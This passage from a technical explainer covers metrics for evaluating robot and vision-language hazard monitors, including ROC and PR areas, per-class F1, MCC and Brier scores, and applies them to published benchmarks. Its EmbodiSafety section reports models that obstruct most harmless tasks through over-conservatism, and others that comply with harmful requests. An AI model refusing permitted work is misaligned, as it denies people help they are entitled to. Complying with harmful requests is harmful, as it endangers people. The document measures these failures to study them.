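The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in the workplace as in the test, but they may differ. Benchmark designers often choose safe cases that resemble dangerous ones. Every harmless instruction in *GuardianBench* is set near something that another instruction could turn into a hazard, while a real robot spends much of its day away from such things. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much lower in use than in the test. It could also be higher if the robot encounters lighting or furniture that the developers never tried.

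False alarms also tend to come in runs, because whatever caused the error in one frame, such as a shadow, is usually still there in the next. The 180 mistaken frames an hour might make up only a dozen separate interruptions. These runs also make it less effective to require several flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, or 9 an hour, and cut recall on a given pair of unsafe frames to 81%. If a shadow persists, the rule might remove hardly any false alarms. The section on warnings over time covers how testers count such alarms.

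A precision figure is therefore only meaningful together with the prevalence of hazards in the test data. If a developer publishes recall and the false-alarm rate, buyers can work out precision for their own site from the prevalence there. Precision measured on a balanced test will almost certainly be higher than the precision they would get in use.

### Moving the threshold

So far each classifier has had one recall and one false-alarm rate. A classifier that outputs a probability has a pair for every threshold, and reducing the threshold never lowers either.

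Here is an invented example with ten frames, two of them unsafe. The classifier gives the unsafe frames probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30. Two of the eight safe frames get 0.60 and 0.40, and the other six get less than 0.30. The last column shows the precision if the test contains ten copies of every safe frame.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Precision, ten times the safe frames |
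|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 2.4% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where nothing triggers an alarm, to the top right, where everything does. A classifier that assigns probabilities at random follows the diagonal. Duplicating all the safe frames makes hazards rarer but does not change the curve, because neither recall nor the false-alarm rate depends on prevalence.

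The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same thresholds, and it drops as the number of safe frames grows. Its baseline also drops, because a random classifier's precision equals the prevalence at every threshold. The prevalence is 20% for the ten frames and 2.4% after the copying.

The area under each curve summarizes the whole sweep in one number. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. The unsafe frame at 0.80 scores higher than all eight safe frames and the one at 0.30 scores higher than six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

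A common way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve is to average the precision at each unsafe case's score. Here that gives (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. With ten copies of each safe frame, AUROC stays at 0.875, while this estimate falls to (1/1 + 2/22)/2, about 0.55.

A model that outputs only a verdict gives a single point on the ROC plot instead of a curve, but that point still helps compare models that warn at different rates. In *GuardianBench*, Mistral-Large caught 47.9% of hazards against 31.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and it flagged 23.8% of harmless instructions against 5.6%. If 19% of Claude's approvals were turned into warnings at random, its false-alarm rate would rise to Mistral-Large's 23.8% and its recall to about 45%. So roughly 13 of the 16 percentage points between the two models' recall come from warning more often, and the other 3 come from better telling hazards from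 harmless instructions.

### The dispute over which area to use

The ROC curve doesn't move with prevalence, and people disagree about whether that makes it a good or a bad choice for rare events.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead when positive cases are rare. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC plots look identical, but the same point on the curve represents 500 hits and 160 false alarms in the first test, and 500 hits and 1,600 false alarms in the second. Precision at that point falls from about 76% to about 24%. The false-alarm rate is 16% in both tests, so a reader has to take the class sizes into account to realise that most alarms in the second test are wrong.

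For a real example, Saito and Rehmsmeier compared five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules, on a roundworm genome with 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of just 0.054. MiRFinder had the best precision-recall area, 0.106, but a much lower AUROC of 0.772. Random guessing would have a precision-recall area of about 0.008 at this prevalence, so both programs did far better than chance, but a biologist who followed up RNAmicro's predictions would mostly find false positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier also reviewed 33 published studies that tested a common type of classifier on large imbalanced datasets, of which 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves.

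The opposite case comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (AUPRC is the precision-recall area). They argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer it. Their starting point is a pair of formulas. For each positive case, set the threshold at that case's score. Let *F* be the false-alarm rate at that threshold and *A* the share of all cases that trigger an alarm. Then, averaging over the positive cases,

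AUROC = 1 − average of *F*

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of *F*/*A*

In the ten-frame example, *F* is 0 at the first unsafe frame and 0.25 at the second, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. *A* is 0.1 at the first and 0.4 at the second. The average of *F*/*A* is therefore 0.3125, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.75, the same as before.

The prevalence *p* is the same for every classifier on a given test, so when comparing classifiers, the only difference between the formulas that matters is the division by *A*. Since *A* is small when the threshold is high, AUPRC puts most weight on false alarms with high scores, while AUROC weighs all false alarms equally.

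If a classifier ranks ten frames by danger score, highest first, and the two unsafe frames come second and seventh, its AUROC is 0.625 and its AUPRC is 0.39. Swapping either unsafe frame with the safe frame just above it raises AUROC to 0.6875. AUPRC rises to 0.64 if the second-place frame moves up, but only to 0.42 if the seventh-place frame does. Yet the hazard in second place would set off the alarm at most reasonable thresholds anyway, while the robot is likely to miss the one in seventh place. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC for choosing between models when misses are the more serious error, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC when false positives are, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs.

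They also object that AUPRC tends to favour improvements in groups where positives are more common, which matters for robots that work in several places. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC helped the first group far more. In one version, the ranking for the second group got worse. Experiments on four real datasets showed a milder effect, which grew with the difference in prevalence between the groups. In the recordings that Farooq and colleagues used, 10.4% of the PAL Robotics frames are unsafe and only 1.25% of the HuRoN frames are, so choosing a classifier by AUPRC on the pooled recordings could favour the one that does better in the PAL Robotics building.

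McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only works that do not make it.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly defend the precision-recall plot, as a way to show readers how far to trust an alarm. McDermott and colleagues accept that curves are useful for communicating with the people who deploy a system, and that a high AUROC can mislead readers about performance. They object to using the area under the precision-recall curve to choose between models. It is therefore consistent to show buyers the curve without ranking models by the area under it.

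A robot that makes one safety decision a second cannot use a low threshold, however harmful its misses are, because even a 5% false-alarm rate makes it unusable. Its mistakes among the high scores therefore matter a great deal. McDermott and colleagues argue that such mistakes matter little when misses are harmful, because the user will choose a low threshold. That seems right for cancer screening, which makes one decision per patient every year or two and can send doubtful cases for a second test.

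That is only a limited point in favour of AUPRC, because how strongly it favours the high scores depends on the prevalence in the test set. In robot benchmarks this is often around half, which is unrelated to the prevalence in the workplace. An AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than guessing when half the test cases are unsafe, but it is a strong result when 4% are. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but it gives equal weight to false-alarm rates of 1% and 60%, and no robot will run at 60%.

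### Recall at a false-alarm rate the robot can afford

A more direct measure is recall at the threshold that produces the maximum tolerable number of false alarms. If the limit is one false alarm an hour and the classifier makes one decision a second, the false-alarm rate can be at most 1 in 3,600, or about 0.028%.

Two of the classifiers that Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated have the same AUROC, 0.80, but score positives differently. The first gives most positives a fairly high score, but many negatives score as high. The second gives some positives scores that almost no negative reaches. Because the simulation uses simple score distributions, recall can be calculated from the false-alarm rate *f*. It is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁴ for the first classifier and the fourth root of *f* for the second.

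| False-alarm rate | Recall, first classifier | Recall, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| 16% | 50.2% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 17.8% |
| 1 in 3,600 | 0.1% | 12.9% |

Both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.80, but at one false alarm an hour, the first catches one hazard in 900 and the second catches about one in eight. Neither catches enough hazards to protect people, and a reader couldn't tell that from the AUROC alone. The first classifier is better if false alarms do so little harm that a 50% false alarm rate is acceptable, which might be true of software that selects recordings for engineers to review later.

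Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't depend on how common hazards are in the test. It is also a single number, and the false-alarm limit can be stated in terms an operator understands, such as alarms per hour. Ahmed and colleagues already set their monitor's alarm threshold this way, using the scores from successful runs.

The measure has weaknesses too. The choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could pick the one that gives the most favorable results, so it is best to report several. Very low limits also require a lot of safe data, since 1,000 safe frames are too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 1 in 3,600 from zero. A threshold set on one building's safe frames may produce a different false-alarm rate in another. Choosing a limit means weighing the harm of missed hazards against the disruption of needless stops, which the section on calibration discusses.

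### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

Even a good AUROC can measure something other than what the robot needs. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) studied simulated robots whose policies produce half a second of movement at a time. The policies are partly random, so sampling one 16 times gives 16 slightly different candidate movements. A safety filter could then execute one it predicts will be safe.

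Bolla trained six models, called critics, to predict whether a candidate movement would break a safety rule. The rules forbid moving an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm, pressing with more than 200 newtons, tilting a carried object too far, and letting the arm collide with itself. The simulator supplied the correct answers by running all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate movement as input, while the sixth received only the state of the scene before the movement.

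Researchers usually score such critics by pooling the candidates from all decisions and computing one AUROC. The five critics that received the candidate as input scored between 0.778 and 0.864. The critic that received no information about the movement scored 0.864, matching the best of the five.

This happens because almost every pair in the pool compares movements from two different decisions. With 1,000 decisions, only about one pair in 1,000 compares two movements from the same state. A critic can get most pairs right by scoring a gripper wedged between two bowls as being in more danger than one above an empty table. The pooled AUROC measured how well the critic separated dangerous situations from safer ones, and contained almost no information about how well it could choose between movements.

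To measure how well the critics choose among candidates, Bolla computed AUROC among the 16 candidates of each decision that had both safe and unsafe ones, then averaged across decisions. Five critics scored 0.551 to 0.560. The sixth necessarily scores 0.5 because it gives all 16 candidates the same score. When the policy's first candidate was unsafe and a safe one existed, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time (95% interval 47% to 64%), compared with 39% for picking at random.

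Choosing a safe action also requires far more precise information than recognising danger. Bolla gave the filter an exact copy of the simulator, then added errors to the object positions. On one set of tasks, with a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still recognised when the first candidate action was unsafe, with an AUROC of 0.95. But it picked a safe candidate only 61% of the time, down from 100% without the errors, compared with 28% by chance.

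Whether pooled AUROC is the right measure depends on what the robot does after the alarm. If the robot can only stop and call a person, the score should reflect how dangerous the situation is, which pooled AUROC roughly measures, subject to the problems with rare hazards described above. If the robot uses the score to choose among its own movements, the score must rank the movements available in the same state. Bolla points out that *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports a pooled AUROC for a model that scores candidate movements but does not test whether the model can rank them.

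The critics' poor ranking may partly reflect their training. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, under 4%, had both safe and unsafe candidates, and all came from one policy. In a later check, the critics ranked candidates slightly better when trained on more of these decisions, but the rate at which they picked a safe one did not detectably change.

A robot with a good fallback may need less ranking of candidate movements. When Bolla replaced the choice among candidates with one of two short movements that lift the arm out of the way, the filter's safety rate came within 0.8 percentage points of the full version's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on another. The simpler filter still needed the exact simulator to compare the planned movement with the lift, and a real robot has no such simulator.

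## Per-class results and the averages built on them

Most of the recalls and precisions so far are for classifiers that choose between two labels. A robot that can slow down as well as stop also needs a label in between, such as the "potentially unsafe" class that Farooq and colleagues used for their navigation robots. Each label then has its own precision and recall, and published results often reduce these to one average across the labels.

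### Reading a table with a row for every class

Classifier A is a hypothetical classifier tested on 1,000 frames with the same mix of classes as those recordings. Each row of its confusion matrix shows the labels the classifier gave to frames of one true class.

| True class | Labelled safe | Labelled potentially unsafe | Labelled unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 640 | 70 | 6 | 716 |
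| Potentially unsafe | 110 | 125 | 8 | 243 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 25 | 6 | 41 |
| Total | 760 | 220 | 20 | 1,000 |

Recall comes from a row and precision from a column. Classifier A labelled 6 of the 41 unsafe frames "unsafe", a recall of 14.6%. It used that label 20 times, so its precision is 6/20, or 30%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*t* / (*n* + *m*)

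Here *n* is the number of frames truly in the class, *m* is the number that carry its label, and *t* is the number that are in both groups. For the unsafe class, F1 is 12/61, or 19.7%. Most papers print only the per-class summary:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 84.2% | 89.4% | 86.7% | 716 |
| Potentially unsafe | 56.8% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 243 |
| Unsafe | 30.0% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 41 |

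The bottom row, for unsafe frames, matters most, and the result there is very poor. Classifier A labelled only 6 of the 41 frames correctly. The confusion matrix shows that its errors were somewhat less serious than this suggests. It called 25 of the other 35 frames "potentially unsafe", which would still slow the robot, and only 10 "safe", which would let the robot drive on at full speed. Classifier A therefore gave some warning on 31 of the 41 frames.

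A hypothetical Classifier B is identical except that it calls 25 of the unsafe frames "safe" and 10 "potentially unsafe". Its unsafe row in the summary, its accuracy and all three recalls are the same. But a robot running on Classifier B would ignore two and a half times as many unsafe frames, and only the full confusion matrix shows this clearly.

### Four averages

Three of the common averages come straight from the per-class table. With *K* classes, and *n* of the *N* cases truly in a given class:

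- Macro-F1 = (1/*K*) × sum over classes of F1
- Weighted F1 = sum over classes of (*n*/*N*) × F1
- Balanced accuracy = (1/*K*) × sum over classes of recall

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the counts themselves. For two classes it is

MCC = (hits × all-clears − false alarms × misses) / √(alarms × non-alarms × unsafe cases × safe cases)

where "all-clears" means the correct ones. The table of 100 frames in the opening section had 3 hits, 84 correct all-clears, 12 false alarms and 1 miss, which gives 240/√489,600, or 0.34. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one whose labels have nothing to do with the truth gets about 0. For more than two classes, let *T* be the total number of correct labels:

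MCC = (*TN* − sum of *nm*) / √((*N*² − sum of *m*²)(*N*² − sum of *n*²))

The numerator subtracts the correct labels one would expect by chance, much as Gilbert did with Finley's tornadoes.

A classifier that labels every one of the same 1,000 frames safe has a precision of 71.6% and a recall of 100% on the safe class, which gives an F1 of 83.4%. Its F1 on the other two classes is 0. Macro-F1 is therefore 83.4/3, or 27.8%, and balanced accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0)/3, or 33.3%. Weighted F1 is 0.716 × 83.4%, or about 60%. MCC is 0 by convention, because its formula gives 0/0.

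| Classifier | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 71.6% | 59.8% | 27.8% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Classifier A | 77.1% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 51.8% | 0.43 |
| Classifier B | 77.1% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 0.42 |
| Calls every unsafe frame "safe", otherwise perfect | 95.9% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 66.7% | 0.90 |

Weighted F1 is little help with rare hazards because it weights each class by its prevalence. The unsafe class can therefore add at most 4.1 points, just as with accuracy. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy do show that the always-safe classifier performs badly.

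They are much less useful for exposing the classifier in the last row, which never catches a hazard but beats Classifier A on every average. Total failure on one class lowers the highest possible balanced accuracy by a third when there are three classes, but by only a sixth when there are six. Adding finer labels to a test therefore makes the hazard class count for less.

Macro-F1 is also slightly higher for Classifier B than for Classifier A (by 0.3 points), although Classifier B is the more dangerous of the two. Each mislabelled unsafe frame lowers the precision of the label it is given. The classifiers assign "safe" more than 700 times, so 15 extra mistakes barely lower its precision, while the same 15 noticeably lower the precision of "potentially unsafe".

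Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, so it does not fall as hazards become rarer and a larger share of alarms are false. The detector in the previous section, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, has a balanced accuracy of 92.5% at every prevalence. Its MCC is 0.85 when half the frames are unsafe, 0.60 at 4%, and 0.04 at one in 10,000. MCC is the better summary in that respect, but neither MCC nor F1 changes if the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped while the hits and correct all-clears stay the same. Both formulas treat a missed collision and a needless stop as equally bad.

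### What lifted the best Macro-F1 in the navigation test

Adding odometry and LiDAR readings to Qwen's 32 camera frames raised its Macro-F1 from 40.88% to 44.87%, and no other configuration that Farooq and colleagues ran scored higher. A reader who relies on Macro-F1 because accuracy misleads on unbalanced data might well conclude that the version with sensor readings is the safer monitor.

The "potentially unsafe" class accounts for about 11 of the 12 F1 points gained across the three classes when sensor readings were added, and so for most of the four-point gain in Macro-F1. F1 on that class was 50.1% with sensor readings. The paper's main text doesn't give its F1 with images alone, but the accuracy, recalls and Macro-F1 for images alone imply about 39%, provided Qwen almost never answered "unsafe". F1 on the safe class hardly changed. F1 on the unsafe class was 0 with images alone and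 can't have been above roughly 2% with sensors, given how few unsafe frames any configuration caught.

The monitor with the best Macro-F1 in the study therefore recognised at most 15 of 1,419 unsafe frames as unsafe. A monitor could have reached even a 65% Macro-F1 without recognising any of them.

### Separate rates for each direction of error

One remedy is to count errors by what they would make the robot do instead of averaging over classes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,632 cases built around six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a clarifying question, proceed under safety constraints, recover from a failed attempt without help, or hand over to a human. In 1,092 "snapshot" cases, the model receives one image and chooses among the first four responses. In 540 "trajectory" cases, it receives two to eight frames in order and chooses among all six.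 A video generator made the images because staging such hazards would be dangerous.

The benchmark's main score is strict. A decision counts only if the model picks the right response, identifies the risk correctly and proposes a workable next step, with another model (GPT-5) judging the last two. Beside it stand three error rates:

- Harmful acceptance is the share of cases calling for refusal in which the model proceeds.
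- Under-conservatism is the share of cases calling for refusal, clarification, constraints or a human in which it proceeds.
- Over-conservatism is the share of harmless cases in which it does anything other than proceed.

These are the snapshot results for six of the sixteen reference models, and for one that Cui and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | Complete decisions correct | Harmful acceptance | Under-conservatism | Over-conservatism |
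|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 0.4% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 18.0% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% | 25.2% | 66.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 82.6% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B (Qwen3.5-4B after training) | 52.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 17.4% |

The small untrained Qwen model beats the large one by 13 points on complete decisions, but it proceeds without intervening in nearly two thirds of the cases that call for some intervention, and it complies with 18% of the harmful requests. The large model almost never does either, but it obstructs 83% of harmless tasks. Averaging over the classes doesn't help, because it still favors the small model. The mean of the four per-response scores, which Cui and colleagues also report, is 37.7% for the small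 model and 23.0% for the large one. The small model's average comes from harmless cases, of which it passes 89.8%, and from refusals. It passes none of the cases that call for a question and 1.2% of those that call for constraints.

Neither model is fit to run a robot, but they fail in opposite ways, and anyone choosing between them needs to know how each one fails.

The three error rates don't count some mistakes, such as asking a question when the model should refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the wrong response in about 299 snapshots. About 130 of those were needless restrictions and 38 were omitted interventions, so in the remaining 130 or so it confused one cautious response with another. This is probably the least harmful kind of mistake for a robot's immediate safety, though it could still matter to a person waiting for help.

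The rates also have to be read together, because a program that always refuses scores 0% on harmful acceptance and under-conservatism but 100% on over-conservatism. Training on about 40,000 examples moved the small Qwen model some way toward always refusing. On trajectories, complete decisions rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and harmful acceptance and under-conservatism both fell to zero. But over-conservatism rose from 47.4% to 71.9%, and the share of recoverable failures that the model handed to a human rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

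The high over-conservatism of the strong models seems to reflect too much caution rather than debatable "harmless" labels. Cui and colleagues had three more experts label 320 cases without seeing the reference answers. On harmless snapshots, the experts' majority agreed with the reference 96% of the time, and they seldom thought any other response acceptable.

### Strange scenes and dangerous ones

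Over-caution may come partly from mistaking the unusual for the dangerous. A red costume at an emergency scene, for example, can look like blood. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether each image shows a hazard and whether it shows an anomaly. A scene is a hazard if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm. It is an anomaly if something visible clearly violates expectations for that place.

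Their 610 generated images divide into 213 that are neither, 113 that are only anomalous, 111 that are only hazardous and 173 that are both. For the test they cut the four groups to equal size. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral answered under several kinds of prompt. One led the model through the two questions step by step, and another showed it four worked examples first. The figures for three of the models are:

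| Model and prompt | Hazard precision | Hazard recall | Hazard F1 | Anomaly precision | Anomaly recall | Anomaly F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 71% | 97% | 82% | 65% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, four examples | 80% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 78% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step | 68% | 98% | 80% | 61% | 89% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, four examples | 82% | 88% | 85% | 60% | 88% | 72% |
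| Ministral 14B, step by step | 60% | 99% | 75% | 51% | 97% | 67% |
| Ministral 14B, four examples | 75% | 83% | 79% | 62% | 78% | 69% |

With groups of equal size, half the images are hazards and half are anomalies. A program that always answers yes to both questions therefore gets 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67% on each. Ministral 14B, prompted step by step, does no better than that on anomalies.

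The hazard columns also show a combined score rising while misses increase. Giving GPT-4.1 examples raised its hazard F1 from 82% to 85%, but the share of hazards it missed rose from 3% to 10%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 rose by five points while misses went from 2% to 12%. F1 rose because there were fewer false alarms, and GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate must have dropped from roughly 40% to 22%. On a test where half the images are dangerous, that drop was enough to outweigh the extra misses in F1. Many robot operators would also consider this an improvement, but the F1 column doesn't show them the increase in missed hazards.

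Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models often mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. Hazard precision alone can't establish that, because a false alarm on an ordinary kitchen lowers it just as much as one on a kitchen with a ladder in the sink. The evidence has to come from images that are unusual but harmless, which can be identified only because each image has separate labels for unusualness and danger. Models newer than GPT-4.1 may make this mistake less often.

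### Which hazard, and where

The guard model *EMBGUARD* outputs a verdict, a risk type and a description of the hazard. Choi and colleagues score the three separately, and they score the risk type only on risky cases. A second model judges the descriptions, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators. The main test has 329 hand-curated real-world scenes, and another 563 cases come from the same generator as the training data.

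Choi and colleagues tested eleven open models on real-world scenes, and none answered the risky-or-not question correctly more than 49.7% of the time, about what random guessing would score on a test with similar numbers of risky and harmless cases. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 49.5%. It chose the right risk type in 56.4% of risky cases, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven types, but named the hazard correctly in only 26.7%. A model can evidently answer "electrical" without identifying the power strip under the plant. On the generated cases, the same model scored 71.3% on risky-or-not, 60.0% on risk type and 51.2% on naming the hazard, so the artificial images were much easier. Choi and colleagues report that their own small guards perform about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and raise fewer false alarms.

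Studies can also break down results by where the hazard occurs. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, generated 1,207 images from written accounts of laboratory scenes. The images cover five areas of laboratory work, and 37.4% of them are hazardous. A scene counts as hazardous only if a definite failure is visible, such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection. The table gives results for five of the seven models they tested on images alone. The last five columns are F1 scores.

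| Model | Unreadable answers | Precision | Recall | Biology | Chemistry | Cryogenic liquids | Physics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 87% | 86% | 77% | 90% | 74% | 81% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 85% | 85% | 81% | 88% | 73% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 98% | 52% | 74% | 73% | 44% | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 94% | 47% | 43% | 66% | 75% | 54% | 61% |
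| Llama 3.2 11B | 58% | 79% | 31% | 66% | 41% | 87% | 37% | 33% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has an overall F1 of 68%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 62%. On cryogenic scenes, however, Claude leads by 31 points, so a laboratory that works with liquid nitrogen would choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall scores. On biology scenes, Qwen leads by 31 points.

Llama's 87% on cryogenic liquids is the highest score in that column, but it means very little because Chakraborty and colleagues score only the answers their software could read, and 76% of Llama's answers on this subject were unreadable. A monitor that gives no usable answer on a frame hasn't caught the hazard in it, so counting unreadable answers as misses would be more cautious.

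The two Gemini models' lead is also somewhat doubtful. The researchers generated 1,970 images and kept those that Gemini 3 Pro judged to match the written scene, so images whose hazards Gemini 3 Pro could not make out tended to be excluded from the test. A Google model also generated the images, and Lu and colleagues left Google's models out of their averages for household hazards because of a similar connection.

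When the models received a written list of the objects in the scene and how they related to one another instead of an image, Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 rose from 68% to 93% and Claude's from 62% to 94%. The models could mostly tell when a described scene was dangerous, but they failed to see the danger in the image. Lu and colleagues' finding that the models' explanations didn't mention most of the missed hazards supports this.

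### How much a single row can bear

Breaking results down leaves fewer cases in each row. The trajectory half of *EmbodiSafety* has 57 harmless cases, so the over-conservatism rates of Claude Opus 5.5 (42.1%) and GPT-6 Astra (26.3%) correspond to 24 and 15 cases. Chakraborty and colleagues also collected real photographs, 13 of them hazardous. They trained a small Qwen model to describe the scene before judging it, which raised its recall on the hazardous photographs from 8% to 54%, or from one photograph to seven. A result of 0% harmful acceptance is weaker evidence from 79 cases than from 278. A later section gives the confidence intervals that should accompany such rows.

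Rows with the same name may also measure different things. In the recordings that Farooq and colleagues pooled, a frame with a pedestrian 0.55 m from the robot is "unsafe" in HuRoN, where the limit is 0.6 m, and "potentially unsafe" in CrowdBot, where it is 0.5 m. An obstacle one metre ahead is "safe" for the PAL Robotics robot, while a person at that distance is "potentially unsafe" in HuRoN and CrowdBot. The definitions differ because the robots differ in size and sensors, but the pooled "unsafe" row mixes all three. Definitions differ even more across the other tests. Choi and colleagues count the plant above the power strip as a risk only if the robot is about to water it, whereas a test that shows a picture without an action has to give the scene a single label. A recall of 90% on one benchmark and 60% on another may be due as much to the labels as to the models.

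Some hazards have no row in a per-class table. The seven risk types in *EMBGUARD* include fire, falls and cuts but not choking, so a guard could ignore small objects near a baby without lowering its score. Chakraborty and colleagues dropped ten scenarios whose danger a single image cannot show, and Indukuri and colleagues dropped images on which their annotators could not agree. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they remove cases that a working robot will meet.

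An average can also hide a class that has no examples. Suppose a three-class classifier correctly labels every frame of a recording that contains no unsafe frames. F1 for the unsafe class is then zero divided by zero. Software that skips the class reports a Macro-F1 of 100%, while software that counts it as zero reports 66.7%. Neither score measures whether the classifier would recognise danger.

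## The Brier score and its version for rare classes

AUROC depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks the frames, so it stays the same if the classifier halves every probability it reports. An operator who reads "5% chance of danger" would still want to know that the true figure is 10%. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Let *p* be the predicted probability that a frame is unsafe, and let *y* be 1 if the frame is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Over *N* frames,

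Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum over frames of (*p* − *y*)²

A predicted probability of 0.8 that a frame is unsafe adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors if the frame is unsafe and 0.64 if it is safe. A classifier that is always certain and right scores 0, and one that is always certain and wrong scores 1.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could often improve their marks by forecasting something other than what they expected, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. His formula covers any number of classes:

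(1/*N*) × sum over frames and classes of (*f* − *e*)²

Here *f* is the predicted probability of a class, and *e* is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. This version ranges from 0 to 2, because a forecaster who is certain of the wrong class is off by 1 on that class and by 1 on the class that occurred. With two classes, it is twice the score above. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, also divide by the number of classes, which brings the two-class maximum back to 1. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which formula produced each one.

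The example frame in the opening section had probabilities of 0.45 for safe, 0.35 for potentially unsafe and 0.20 for unsafe. Brier's original formula gives 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.80² = 0.965 if the frame is unsafe and 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.465 if it is safe. The formula ignores the order of the labels. A classifier that assigns an unsafe frame a probability of 1 for either "potentially unsafe" or "safe" gets the maximum penalty of 2, although a robot would slow down for the first label and drive on for the second.

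### Why an honest probability scores best

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a prediction and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* minimizes their expected penalty by reporting *q*. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines the rule as strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the true probability of danger is *q* and the classifier reports *x*. The penalty is (1 − *x*)² with probability *q* and *x*² otherwise, so the expected penalty is

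*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability *x*, and the squared term is zero only when *x* equals the true probability *q*. If *q* is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.30 for reporting 0 and 0.70 for reporting 1. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

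Other natural formulas fail this test. If the penalty is the plain distance between *x* and the outcome, without squaring, the expected penalty is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*x*. For any *q* below 0.5, reporting 0 minimizes it, as Prati and Johari point out. Tuning a hazard classifier on this penalty would push it to report no danger on every frame that is less than 50% likely to be unsafe, which is nearly every frame in ordinary robot recordings. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, reports of 0.01 and 0.49 earn the same accuracy.

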